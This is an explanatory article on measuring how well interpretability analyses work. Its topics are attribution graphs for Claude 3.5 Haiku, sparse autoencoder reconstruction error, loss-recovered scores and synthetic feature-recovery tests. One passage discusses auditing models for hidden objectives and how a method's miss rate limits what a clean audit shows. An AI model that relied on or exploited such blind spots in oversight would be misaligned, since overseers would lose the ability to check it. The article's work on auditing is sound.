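# Disclosing coverage, reconstruction error and failure rates of interpretability analyses

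## What an interpretability report claims, and which numbers could check it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Developers train a language model by adjusting a very large number of values until it predicts text well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. People can't tell why the model produces one answer and not another by reading the finished values. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons by recording the model's internal activity, breaking it into parts and altering the parts to see what changes. AI companies now publish such findings about their own models, mostly as worked examples. To judge the findings, outsiders also need to know how often the method works, and few publications give a figure.

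In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model, reached particular answers. The researchers' main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps behind one answer to one prompt. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", a share they call difficult to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so another team with other prompts and a stricter standard might get a tenth. The case studies all come from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as a biased sample, and add that even a successful case captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

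### Looking inside a model: the Dallas question

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called an activation. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains what an activation can represent using an imaginary model with only three neurons, so each activation has three numbers. Researchers give the model many texts about cats, average the activations and get, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. This average defines a direction in three-dimensional space, and when a later activation points roughly the same way, the text is probably about cats. Researchers call this kind of detector a probe.

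A probe only works for concepts that someone has thought of beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate concepts without that help. An SAE is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild each activation of the first network by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary until the rebuilt activations come close to the originals. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in activation space. Training doesn't name the features, so people or another language model look at the texts on which a feature is active and write a label such as "Texas". These labels can overstate how well a feature matches a concept. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

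Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million features, which imitates part of the computation at each layer instead of rebuilding the activation there. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training text. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas raise the activity of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" raise the activity of a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both lead to features that push the output towards "Austin". A set of parts and connections that produces a behaviour is called a circuit. The graph also has direct connections from the Dallas features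 to the Austin ones, which skip the Texas features.

A graph drawn from an imitation of the model may describe only the imitation. The researchers therefore intervened on the real model, changing some activations by hand and letting the rest of the computation run. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, which are downstream of the "capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

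### Three claims that need different evidence

An author can make three claims from work like this: that the researchers found a Texas step, that this step explains a certain share of the behaviour, or that something else they looked for, such as a hidden motive, is not there.

The claim to have found a Texas step concerns one prompt, so one prompt can support it. The evidence is good because Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of the interventions, and it is hard to see how a memorised sentence about Dallas would turn into "Sacramento". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, gives one reason for caution. The researchers typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect, which inflates the size of an effect more than it casts doubt on its existence.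 Lindsey and colleagues reasonably call their cases "existence proofs".

An intervention shows that changing these features changes the answer on the prompts tested, which supports calling them "a Texas step" but not "the mechanism". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that other pathways may be equally sufficient, and the Dallas shortcut may well be one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with stored facts. Researchers can have strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model and still alter the model's knowledge of it by editing another part.

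Authors often overstep this line, at least in their wording. Joshi and colleagues went through 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. This pilot study graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by their usual causal meaning, so it measures loose language more than wrong results, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, read ten deliberately chosen papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight of the ten used a good score on some validation test as a full or partial substitute for those assumptions.

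An author who claims that the Texas step explains a share of the behaviour has to say what it is a share of. It could be the share of the push towards "Austin" on this one prompt that comes through Texas rather than through the shortcut. It could also be the share of all two-step questions on which the model uses an intermediate step at all. The California swap measures neither. More examples add little if the authors choose them for clarity. If a team tries a hundred prompts and prints the ten best, readers can't tell whether the method worked on ten of the hundred or on ninety.

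The Haiku study contains one result with a proper denominator. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often has features active for the rhyme word before it begins the second line. Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems, inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and found that the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Outsiders can interpret that figure because the poems were sampled at random and the failures were counted. It measures how often the intervention works, but not how often the model plans a rhyme on its own. They also report finding planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the planned word, and the result would look the same in either case.

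Anyone who claims that something is *not* in a model faces this ambiguity in full. Published successes cannot resolve it, because in each of them the method found something. Failures are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. In the attribution graph, almost everything on the scrambled words consisted of error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. In another case, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. That step ran through attention, the part of the model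 that moves information between tokens, which the method treats as fixed.

A clean result is less reassuring the more often the search misses problems. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and runs a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search misses 80% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the 10% to about 8%. If it misses 5% of them, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues consider what would happen if someone used their own method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They conclude that failing to find problems would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

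### Four quantities and who could recompute them

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat an older warning that pictures of a model's components can help researchers build intuitions without making any claim falsifiable. Four quantities would make the claims above falsifiable.

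| Quantity | Question it answers | What it is a share of | Who could recompute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How much of the internal activity did the dictionary fail to rebuild? | The variation in activations over a sample of text | Someone with the model's weights and the dictionary |
| Share of behaviour explained | How much of the behaviour do the named parts account for? | The model's output or score on a stated set of prompts | Someone with the weights, the list of parts and the prompts |
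| False-statement rate | How often is a statement from the analysis wrong? | The statements that the analysis produced | Anyone, if the statements concern published text; otherwise someone with the weights |
| Miss rate | How often does the analysis fail to find something that is there? | The mechanisms that the testers know are present | Someone with the weights who also knows what is in the model; often only the developer |

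Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Haiku dictionary. A rare concept may account for very little of the total activity, so this error doesn't measure the share of the model's concepts that the dictionary lacks. The share of behaviour explained also depends on how it is scored. For a single attribution graph of a smaller model, they got 0.80 with one scoring rule and 0.61 with a stricter one.

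False statements are hard to count because someone has to know the truth. Ameisen and colleagues could check their feature labels for arithmetic by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording when each feature was active. They found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling features from example texts alone. For example, they had taken one feature to represent sums that end in 5, when it was active on pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect labels to be worse in vaguer domains such as refusals, where no such complete list of cases exists.

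An analysis with a low false-statement rate can still have a high miss rate. Suppose a model reaches "Austin" by four routes, and the analysis correctly identifies the Texas route but misses the other three. Its false-statement rate is 0% and its miss rate is 75%.

A reader without access to the model can still check whether a report contains the evidence it needs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a tool in which a language model checks a written circuit explanation for explicit evidence on each item of a checklist. Such a tool can catch a claim that has no evidence in the report, but it cannot establish that the evidence is correct.

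Readers can go further with open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. On 29 May, Anthropic (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weights models and lets users set features to chosen values and observe how the output changes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, report results for the Dallas question on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The Texas features became active before the "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths again ran straight from Dallas to Austin. They also report that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

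The Gemma experiment, which anyone with a suitable computer can repeat, makes the account of Haiku more plausible but does not check any number about Haiku. Outsiders can browse Haiku's published graphs but do not have its weights. Even the weights would not give them the miss rate. Nobody has a full list of the routes by which a model gets from Dallas to Austin, so the share that an analysis overlooked cannot be calculated. To measure a miss rate, researchers have to build a mechanism into a model and then test whether the analysis finds it.

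## How much of a model's activity and performance a sparse dictionary reproduces

Reconstruction error is the easiest of the four quantities to measure, because researchers don't need to know in advance what the model contains. They only have to compare the dictionary's output with the model's own activations. They can also put that output back into the model and see how much worse the model predicts text. Papers usually give both results as percentages, and the two can differ a lot. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that explain 77.6% of the variance in the activations and recover 98.3% of the model's loss. To judge whether such dictionaries are mediocre or nearly perfect, readers need to know how researchers calculate each percentage.

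### Rebuilding the activations

Researchers first choose a place in the model, usually the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds its output to. It therefore carries what the model has computed about a token so far. The researchers then run the model on a large sample of text and store the activation there for every token.

The encoder then scores every dictionary entry by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction learned for that entry, and sets most of the scores to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) uses a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest scores for each token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google dictionaries that use JumpReLU, which keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each entry. The decoder multiplies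 each remaining score by its entry's direction, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.

In an invented example that leaves out the constants, the activation is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). The dictionary has four directions, one along each of the three axes and a fourth at (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.18. If the encoder keeps only the largest score, the decoder returns 1.18 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is about (0.71, 0, 0.94). The squared differences from the original activation add up to 0.068.

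That number means nothing until there is something to compare it with, and the usual comparison is a guess that ignores the token and always returns the average activation. If the average is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the guess has a squared error of 0.72 on this token. The dictionary's error is 9% of that, so it explains 91%. Over a whole sample, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (sum over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum over tokens of ‖x − μ‖²)

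where x is the original activation, x̂ the reconstruction and μ the average activation. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives this formula under the name explained variance. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

An FVE of zero means that the dictionary does no better than predicting the average, and the score can be negative. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports a negative score for a dictionary that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The dictionary was trained on the output of one component of layer 8, where it leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. On the residual stream it leaves 108% unexplained. A dictionary's score therefore applies only to the place in the model where it was measured.

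FVE is also hard to interpret without L0, the average number of active features per token. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a collection on Hugging Face, lists a dictionary that explains 97% of the variance but uses about 1,151 active features per token. The activations contain only 1,536 numbers, so an analyst examining one token would still have about three-quarters as many numbers to read. Width also matters because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature by having an entry for each possible activation. Its FVE and L0 would be ideal, but nobody would learn anything from it. Even an ordinary dictionary with a good FVE may not have found the concepts the model uses, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates with artificial data.

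### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

FVE measures how close the reconstruction is to the activation. To test whether the remaining error affects the model's predictions, researchers run the model on text, replace each activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction, and let the later layers compute as usual. They then compare the model's next-token loss with and without the replacement.

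The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. Researchers average this loss over the test text. The rest of this section uses an invented example in which the model has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the right token. With the reconstruction in place, the loss is 2.3, or a typical probability of 10%. McDougall and colleagues call this rise of 0.3 the delta loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the splice cost.

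Most papers turn the rise into a percentage. For that they need a second model to mark the bottom of the scale, and they get one by ablation. With zero ablation they replace the activation with zeros, and with mean ablation they replace it with the average activation. The score is

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

A third score does without ablation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, uses

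ratio score = 2 − L_spliced / L_original

This score equals 1 when the loss doesn't change and 0 when it doubles. If zero ablation raises the invented model's loss to 12.0 and mean ablation raises it to 7.0, the same dictionary gets three different scores.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0) | 97% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (7.0 − 2.3) / (7.0 − 2.0) | 94% |
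| Ratio score | 2 − 2.3 / 2.0 | 85% |

Zero ablation damages a model so much that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. The ablated model in the example does worse than one that gives equal probability to 100,000 possible tokens, which would have a loss of 11.5. Such a high loss is realistic for the residual stream, because setting it to zero deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. Gao and colleagues warn that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score on this scale. In the example, a dictionary that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would still score 90%, even though it would cut the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 5%.

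Mean ablation gives the later layers an input similar to what they normally receive, so it does less damage and is a stricter baseline. The author has to state which text the average comes from. The ratio score avoids the choice of ablation but depends heavily on how good the original model was. A rise in loss of 0.3 scores about 93% for a weak model with a loss of 4.0, 85% for a model with a loss of 2.0, and 70% for a strong model with a loss of 1.0.

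Readers can reverse any of these conversions if they have the underlying losses. On the zero-ablation scale, multiplying the missing 3% by the gap of 10 between ablated and original loss gives the rise of 0.3. If a report states only "97% of loss recovered", readers can't calculate the rise, which could also be 0.15 or 0.5.

### What a rise in loss is worth

Even the plain rise in loss is hard to judge, because the same change in loss is harder to achieve at some levels than at others. Two models with losses of 4.5 and 5.0 both predict text badly. A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 is the same size but may take many times as much training computation. Loss recovered puts all these changes on one linear scale that starts at a destroyed model, so most of the scale covers the distance between a destroyed model and a bad one. The differences that people care about in a modern model fall within the last few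 percent.

Gao and colleagues propose to express the damage in training compute instead, as the amount of pretraining compute (the computation spent on the main stage of training) needed to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. When they put their dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale, a figure they give in a footnote "for completeness". The Llama dictionaries in *When Safety Speaks a Language* score almost the same, 98.3%, which the paper takes as confirmation that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour. The GPT-4 result shows that a score of 98% can't support that conclusion without the losses used to calculate it.

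Suppose the developer of the invented model has trained smaller models of the same design and found a loss of 2.3 with a tenth of the full compute, 2.15 with a third and 2.0 with all of it. The spliced model has a loss of 2.3, so its compute equivalent is 10%, compared with the dictionary's earlier scores of 97%, 94% and 85%.

The 10% figure is based on average loss and doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's knowledge the dictionary contains. A model with a reconstruction inside it may keep skills that no smaller model has and lose others that small models have, even when its average loss matches a smaller model's. Calculating the figure also requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. The figure covers a replacement at only one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several reconstructions at once, and their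 errors may add up.

Gao and colleagues trained and tested their dictionaries on passages of 64 tokens. Later work on Google's Gemma 2 models found that tokens near the start of a passage are easier to reconstruct. If the same is true of GPT-4, the figure for long documents would be worse than 10%.

### Where variance and loss disagree

FVE and loss would rank dictionaries in the same order if every part of an activation affected the model's performance in proportion to how much it varies. Within a single family of dictionaries, the two rankings roughly agree. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the width, the rise in loss followed the reconstruction error along a smooth curve. The curve no longer held when they changed the number of active features in a dictionary after training it.

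The comparison also fails between different parts of the model. McDougall and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream consistently raise the loss more than dictionaries for the output of a single component, although FVE is roughly the same for both. The residual stream contains the sum of all earlier outputs, so an error there affects much more of what the later layers receive.

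A higher FVE can accompany a larger increase in loss when comparing models too. The research log compares TopK dictionaries for two open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, at a middle layer and with eight active features per token. FVE rises from 81% for the small model to 96% for the larger one, yet splicing raises the small model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76.5%. The larger model has a higher FVE because the formula divides squared error by the total variance of the activations. Its squared error per token is nearly four times as large, but its total variance is 18 times as large.

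The experiment is small, and the experimenter acknowledges in the log that the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlap widely and that each dictionary was trained on only ten million tokens. When the experimenter trained dictionaries with 32 active features on ten times as much text, the order reversed, with the loss rising by 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller. So the experiment doesn't establish that larger models are harder to reconstruct, but the calculation in the log does show that FVE can improve while the errors grow.

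Delisle and Tan explain where such a large denominator comes from. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few positions of the activation and on a few tokens. Early layers write them, and later layers use them to mark tokens on which attention can rest when it has nothing useful to collect. These outliers dominate the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, between 70% and 99.9% of it lies along a single direction, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. A dictionary that gets this one direction right has a high FVE whatever it does with the rest. The overall error splits into two parts:

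unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

where w is the main direction's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w is about 99.89%. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries rebuild the main direction almost exactly and leave 33% of the other variance unexplained. That other variance makes up only 0.11% of the total, and a third of 0.11% is about 0.04%, so the reported FVE is 99.96%. Anyone who took it as the quality of the whole reconstruction would underestimate the error elsewhere by a factor of about 890.

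The outliers also use up the dictionary's capacity. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features in ordinary dictionaries partly followed the main direction. Delisle and Tan therefore subtracted the main direction before training and added it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the error in the remaining variance by up to 33.9% and the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

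Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions vary about equally. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside the main direction by 39.4% but raised the overall error to 2.4 times its previous value. A team that selected dictionaries by overall fraction of variance explained (FVE) would have rejected this one.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of fidelity, because a spliced model can predict text better than the original, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports for its dictionaries. The paper splits the reconstruction error into a component along the direction in which a small change affects the loss most and a component at right angles to it. Almost all of the error was at right angles. Adding that component back raised the loss by 0.33 and removed the improvement. The paper concludes that leaving it out sharpens the predictions.

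Loss recovered would exceed 100% for such a dictionary. This isn't a good result if the purpose is to explain the original model, because a spliced model that predicts better is doing something the original doesn't do. Equal losses can also be misleading. If the original model gives 40% to the right word and 40% to "river", while the spliced model gives 40% to the right word and 40% to "bank", their losses on this token are identical although their predictions differ. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens and would be above zero here.

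### What the error consists of

A developer with a reconstruction error of 20% might plan to train a wider dictionary and bring the error down. The evidence suggests that this will work only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of dictionaries for GPT-4 with different widths and numbers of active features. The fit improved substantially when they added a term that doesn't shrink with width. For a dictionary with k active features, that term is

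floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

With 32 active features, this floor is about 20% of the variance, and with 128 it is about 18%. These figures are extrapolated to dictionaries far wider than any yet trained, so the exact values aren't very reliable. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and they suggest that activations may contain another kind of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of features can't represent efficiently.

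Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error of published dictionaries for open models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They collected about 247,000 activations from each model and computed the dictionaries' error on them. They then fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 of the activations for fitting and the rest for testing.

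The map typically predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. A similar method predicted the size of the error better, accounting for over 90% of its variation in the headline result and 70% to 95% across the dictionaries compared. From this pattern in the errors, Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to reconstruct large sets of directions in activation space. They also ruled out that the map was only correcting the length of the reconstructions, which tend to be about 10% too short, because the errors it predicted pointed in quite different directions from the activations.

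Among dictionaries with a similar L0, the predictable part of the error shrank as width increased. The unpredictable part stayed about the same in the middle layers over several orders of magnitude of width, and declined slightly in other layers. A fitted curve for the total error levelled off above the unpredictable part, which suggests that some of the predictable error would also persist in wider dictionaries.

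Engels and colleagues trained one dictionary on the predictable part of the error and another on the remainder. If the remainder consisted of concepts that a larger dictionary would eventually learn, the dictionary trained on it should do well. That dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automatic test. These modest differences are consistent with the remainder containing fewer undiscovered concepts, but they don't prove it.

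However, the remainder is not harmless, since both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. A better encoder, which searched for the best combination of existing features, lowered the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the remainder almost unchanged. A developer who wants to know whether a wider dictionary would help could therefore report the two parts separately.

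In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, with dictionary reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. For a while, this seemed to mean that dictionaries systematically lose the information most important to the model's predictions.

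Engels and colleagues describe two follow-up studies that replaced Gurnee's random vectors with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared. Activations occupy only part of the space available to them, and most random directions lead to places that later layers hardly respond to, which would explain the change. The 2024 result therefore reflects the weakness of the comparison more than any property of dictionaries. It also shows that the size of an error doesn't determine how much harm it does, which is another reason to publish the loss alongside FVE.

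### What an average leaves out

FVE and loss are both averages over the tokens in a test text, so very different dictionaries can have the same average. The rise of 0.3 in the invented example could come from a rise of 0.3 on every token, or from a rise of 10 on 3% of the tokens and no change on the others.

Topics that interest safety researchers may make up a tiny share of general text. The synthesis of a poison, for example, might account for one token in 10,000. If the dictionary lost all the model's information about that topic and the loss on those tokens rose by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.001. The score on the zero-ablation scale would drop by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for a reader to notice.

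The refusal that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of this. The dictionary's error averaged 21.7%, but error nodes made up almost everything on the scrambled words.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem of reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues could predict the error of much wider dictionaries on each token well by multiplying a narrow dictionary's error on that token by a constant. Large dictionaries therefore have high error on mostly the same text as small ones. A developer can use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to identify the difficult kinds of text and report the error for each.

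A few tokens can also inflate a dictionary's average score. When Delisle and Tan tested Qwen-Scope, Alibaba's published set of dictionaries, on all tokens, the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the overall unexplained share at the layers examined. The two shares became nearly equal after they removed the tokens with extreme activations, about 0.8% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the outliers occur at the first token of a text. Excluding that token cuts the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, whereas in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. An FVE therefore depends on which tokens the researchers counted. McDougall and colleagues state that they excluded the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text.

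### Figures for recent open dictionaries

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 to one million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. McDougall and colleagues plot the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Because Google published the dictionaries, other teams can measure the error, and some have done so as part of other research. For example, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) measures it in a study of how models answer medical questions.

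| Model and place | Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | Gemma Scope 2, 16,384 features | 12% | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Gemma Scope 2, 16,384 features | about 14% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 31 | Qwen-Scope, 65,536 features, 100 active | about 34% | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
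| Llama-3.2-1B, one component of layer 8 | EleutherAI, 131,072 features, 32 active | 35% | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average over layers | 69 active features | 22% | *When Safety Speaks a Language* |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 49,152 features, 1,151 active | 3% | *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* |

The errors in the table do not give a fair ranking of the dictionaries. The dictionary with the lowest error also has by far the most active features. The triage study tried four layers of Qwen3-8B and chose layer 31 for its reconstruction error of 34%, so the error was presumably higher at the other three. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B is an average across layers, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

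The main direction affects some of these dictionaries more than others. Delisle and Tan divided each dictionary's error outside that direction by its overall error, and took the median ratio for each published set. The median was 1.02 to 1.05 for the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. If the 2.1 ratio held for the Gemma 3 1B dictionary, its 12% error would be about 25% outside the main direction.

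Preprocessing explains part of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale each activation to the same length before encoding it. For one of them, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries, with 64 active features, left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The 33% was for their Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary, whose overall error was 0.04%.

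## Whether good reconstruction means the model's concepts were found

Researchers have often assumed that a dictionary with a high FVE has found the concepts the model uses. They reason that if the dictionary can use only 20 of its several thousand entries on each token, the reconstruction will be poor unless the entries point in the right directions.

One problem with this reasoning is that rare concepts barely affect the average error, so training can leave them out. Another is that a wrong dictionary can rebuild the activations as well as the right one. Suppose a model has one direction for "royal" and another for "female", and its activation for the word "queen" is the sum of the two. A dictionary with a single "queen" entry that points along the sum rebuilds this activation exactly. It uses one active feature where the model's own concepts would need two, so it has the same FVE as the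 correct dictionary and a lower L0.

To count how many true features a dictionary contains, researchers use artificial activations made from features they chose themselves.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding up an average of 20 of them at random strengths. They trained four common dictionary designs with 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20. Each dictionary therefore had the right size and sparsity, an advantage that a developer working on a real model doesn't have.

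They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active features can vary between activations. Matryoshka dictionaries consist of nested parts, and the smaller parts are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own. To see which features a dictionary had recovered, they compared each true direction with the closest dictionary entry using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They looked for matches above 0.8.

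In the simpler version of the test, all 3,200 features were equally frequent, so rarity can't explain why some methods failed. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK recovered three. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it enforces its limit on each individual activation, which leaves training less room to settle on other directions.

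The more realistic version had a few frequent features and many rare ones, as real dictionaries do. The most frequent features were active in about 6% of the samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs had an FVE of about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The dictionaries could omit many features with little effect on reconstruction because, in this set-up, the rarer half of the features accounts for less than 1% of all feature activity. The most frequent 9% account for roughly 60%, which is still less than the 71% that the dictionaries explained. The difference must come from entries that match no true feature, or from entries that match true features but stand in for others.

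### More realistic artificial data

Features in this test were independent of each other, whereas concepts in language come in groups and hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and two-thirds of all the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They recommend testing dictionaries with 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real language models also have fewer entries than the model has concepts. Even a perfect dictionary of that size could have separate entries for only a quarter of the features.

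Reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether the true features had been recovered. Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best FVE but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its FVE rose while its recovery fell. The Matryoshka dictionaries had poor FVE and the best recovery.

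Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last in both FVE and recovery. They used their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they show that no design is reliably better at finding features. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, FVE and recovery mostly rise together, but recovery is still low. A BatchTopK dictionary that explained 89% of the variance had an average similarity of only 0.49 between its entries and the true directions.

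A dictionary can also contain the right directions but activate them on the wrong inputs. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* presents a theoretical analysis in which even exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary don't guarantee that the right features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this by treating each dictionary entry as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the detector's activations in which the true feature was present. Recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the detector was active, so one minus recall is the miss rate for that feature. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

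The best dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples of the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations did contain the information. Allowing more active features (a higher L0) raised recall and lowered precision. A developer who publishes a dictionary at one L0 has therefore also chosen a balance between misses and false alarms, whether or not the report mentions it.

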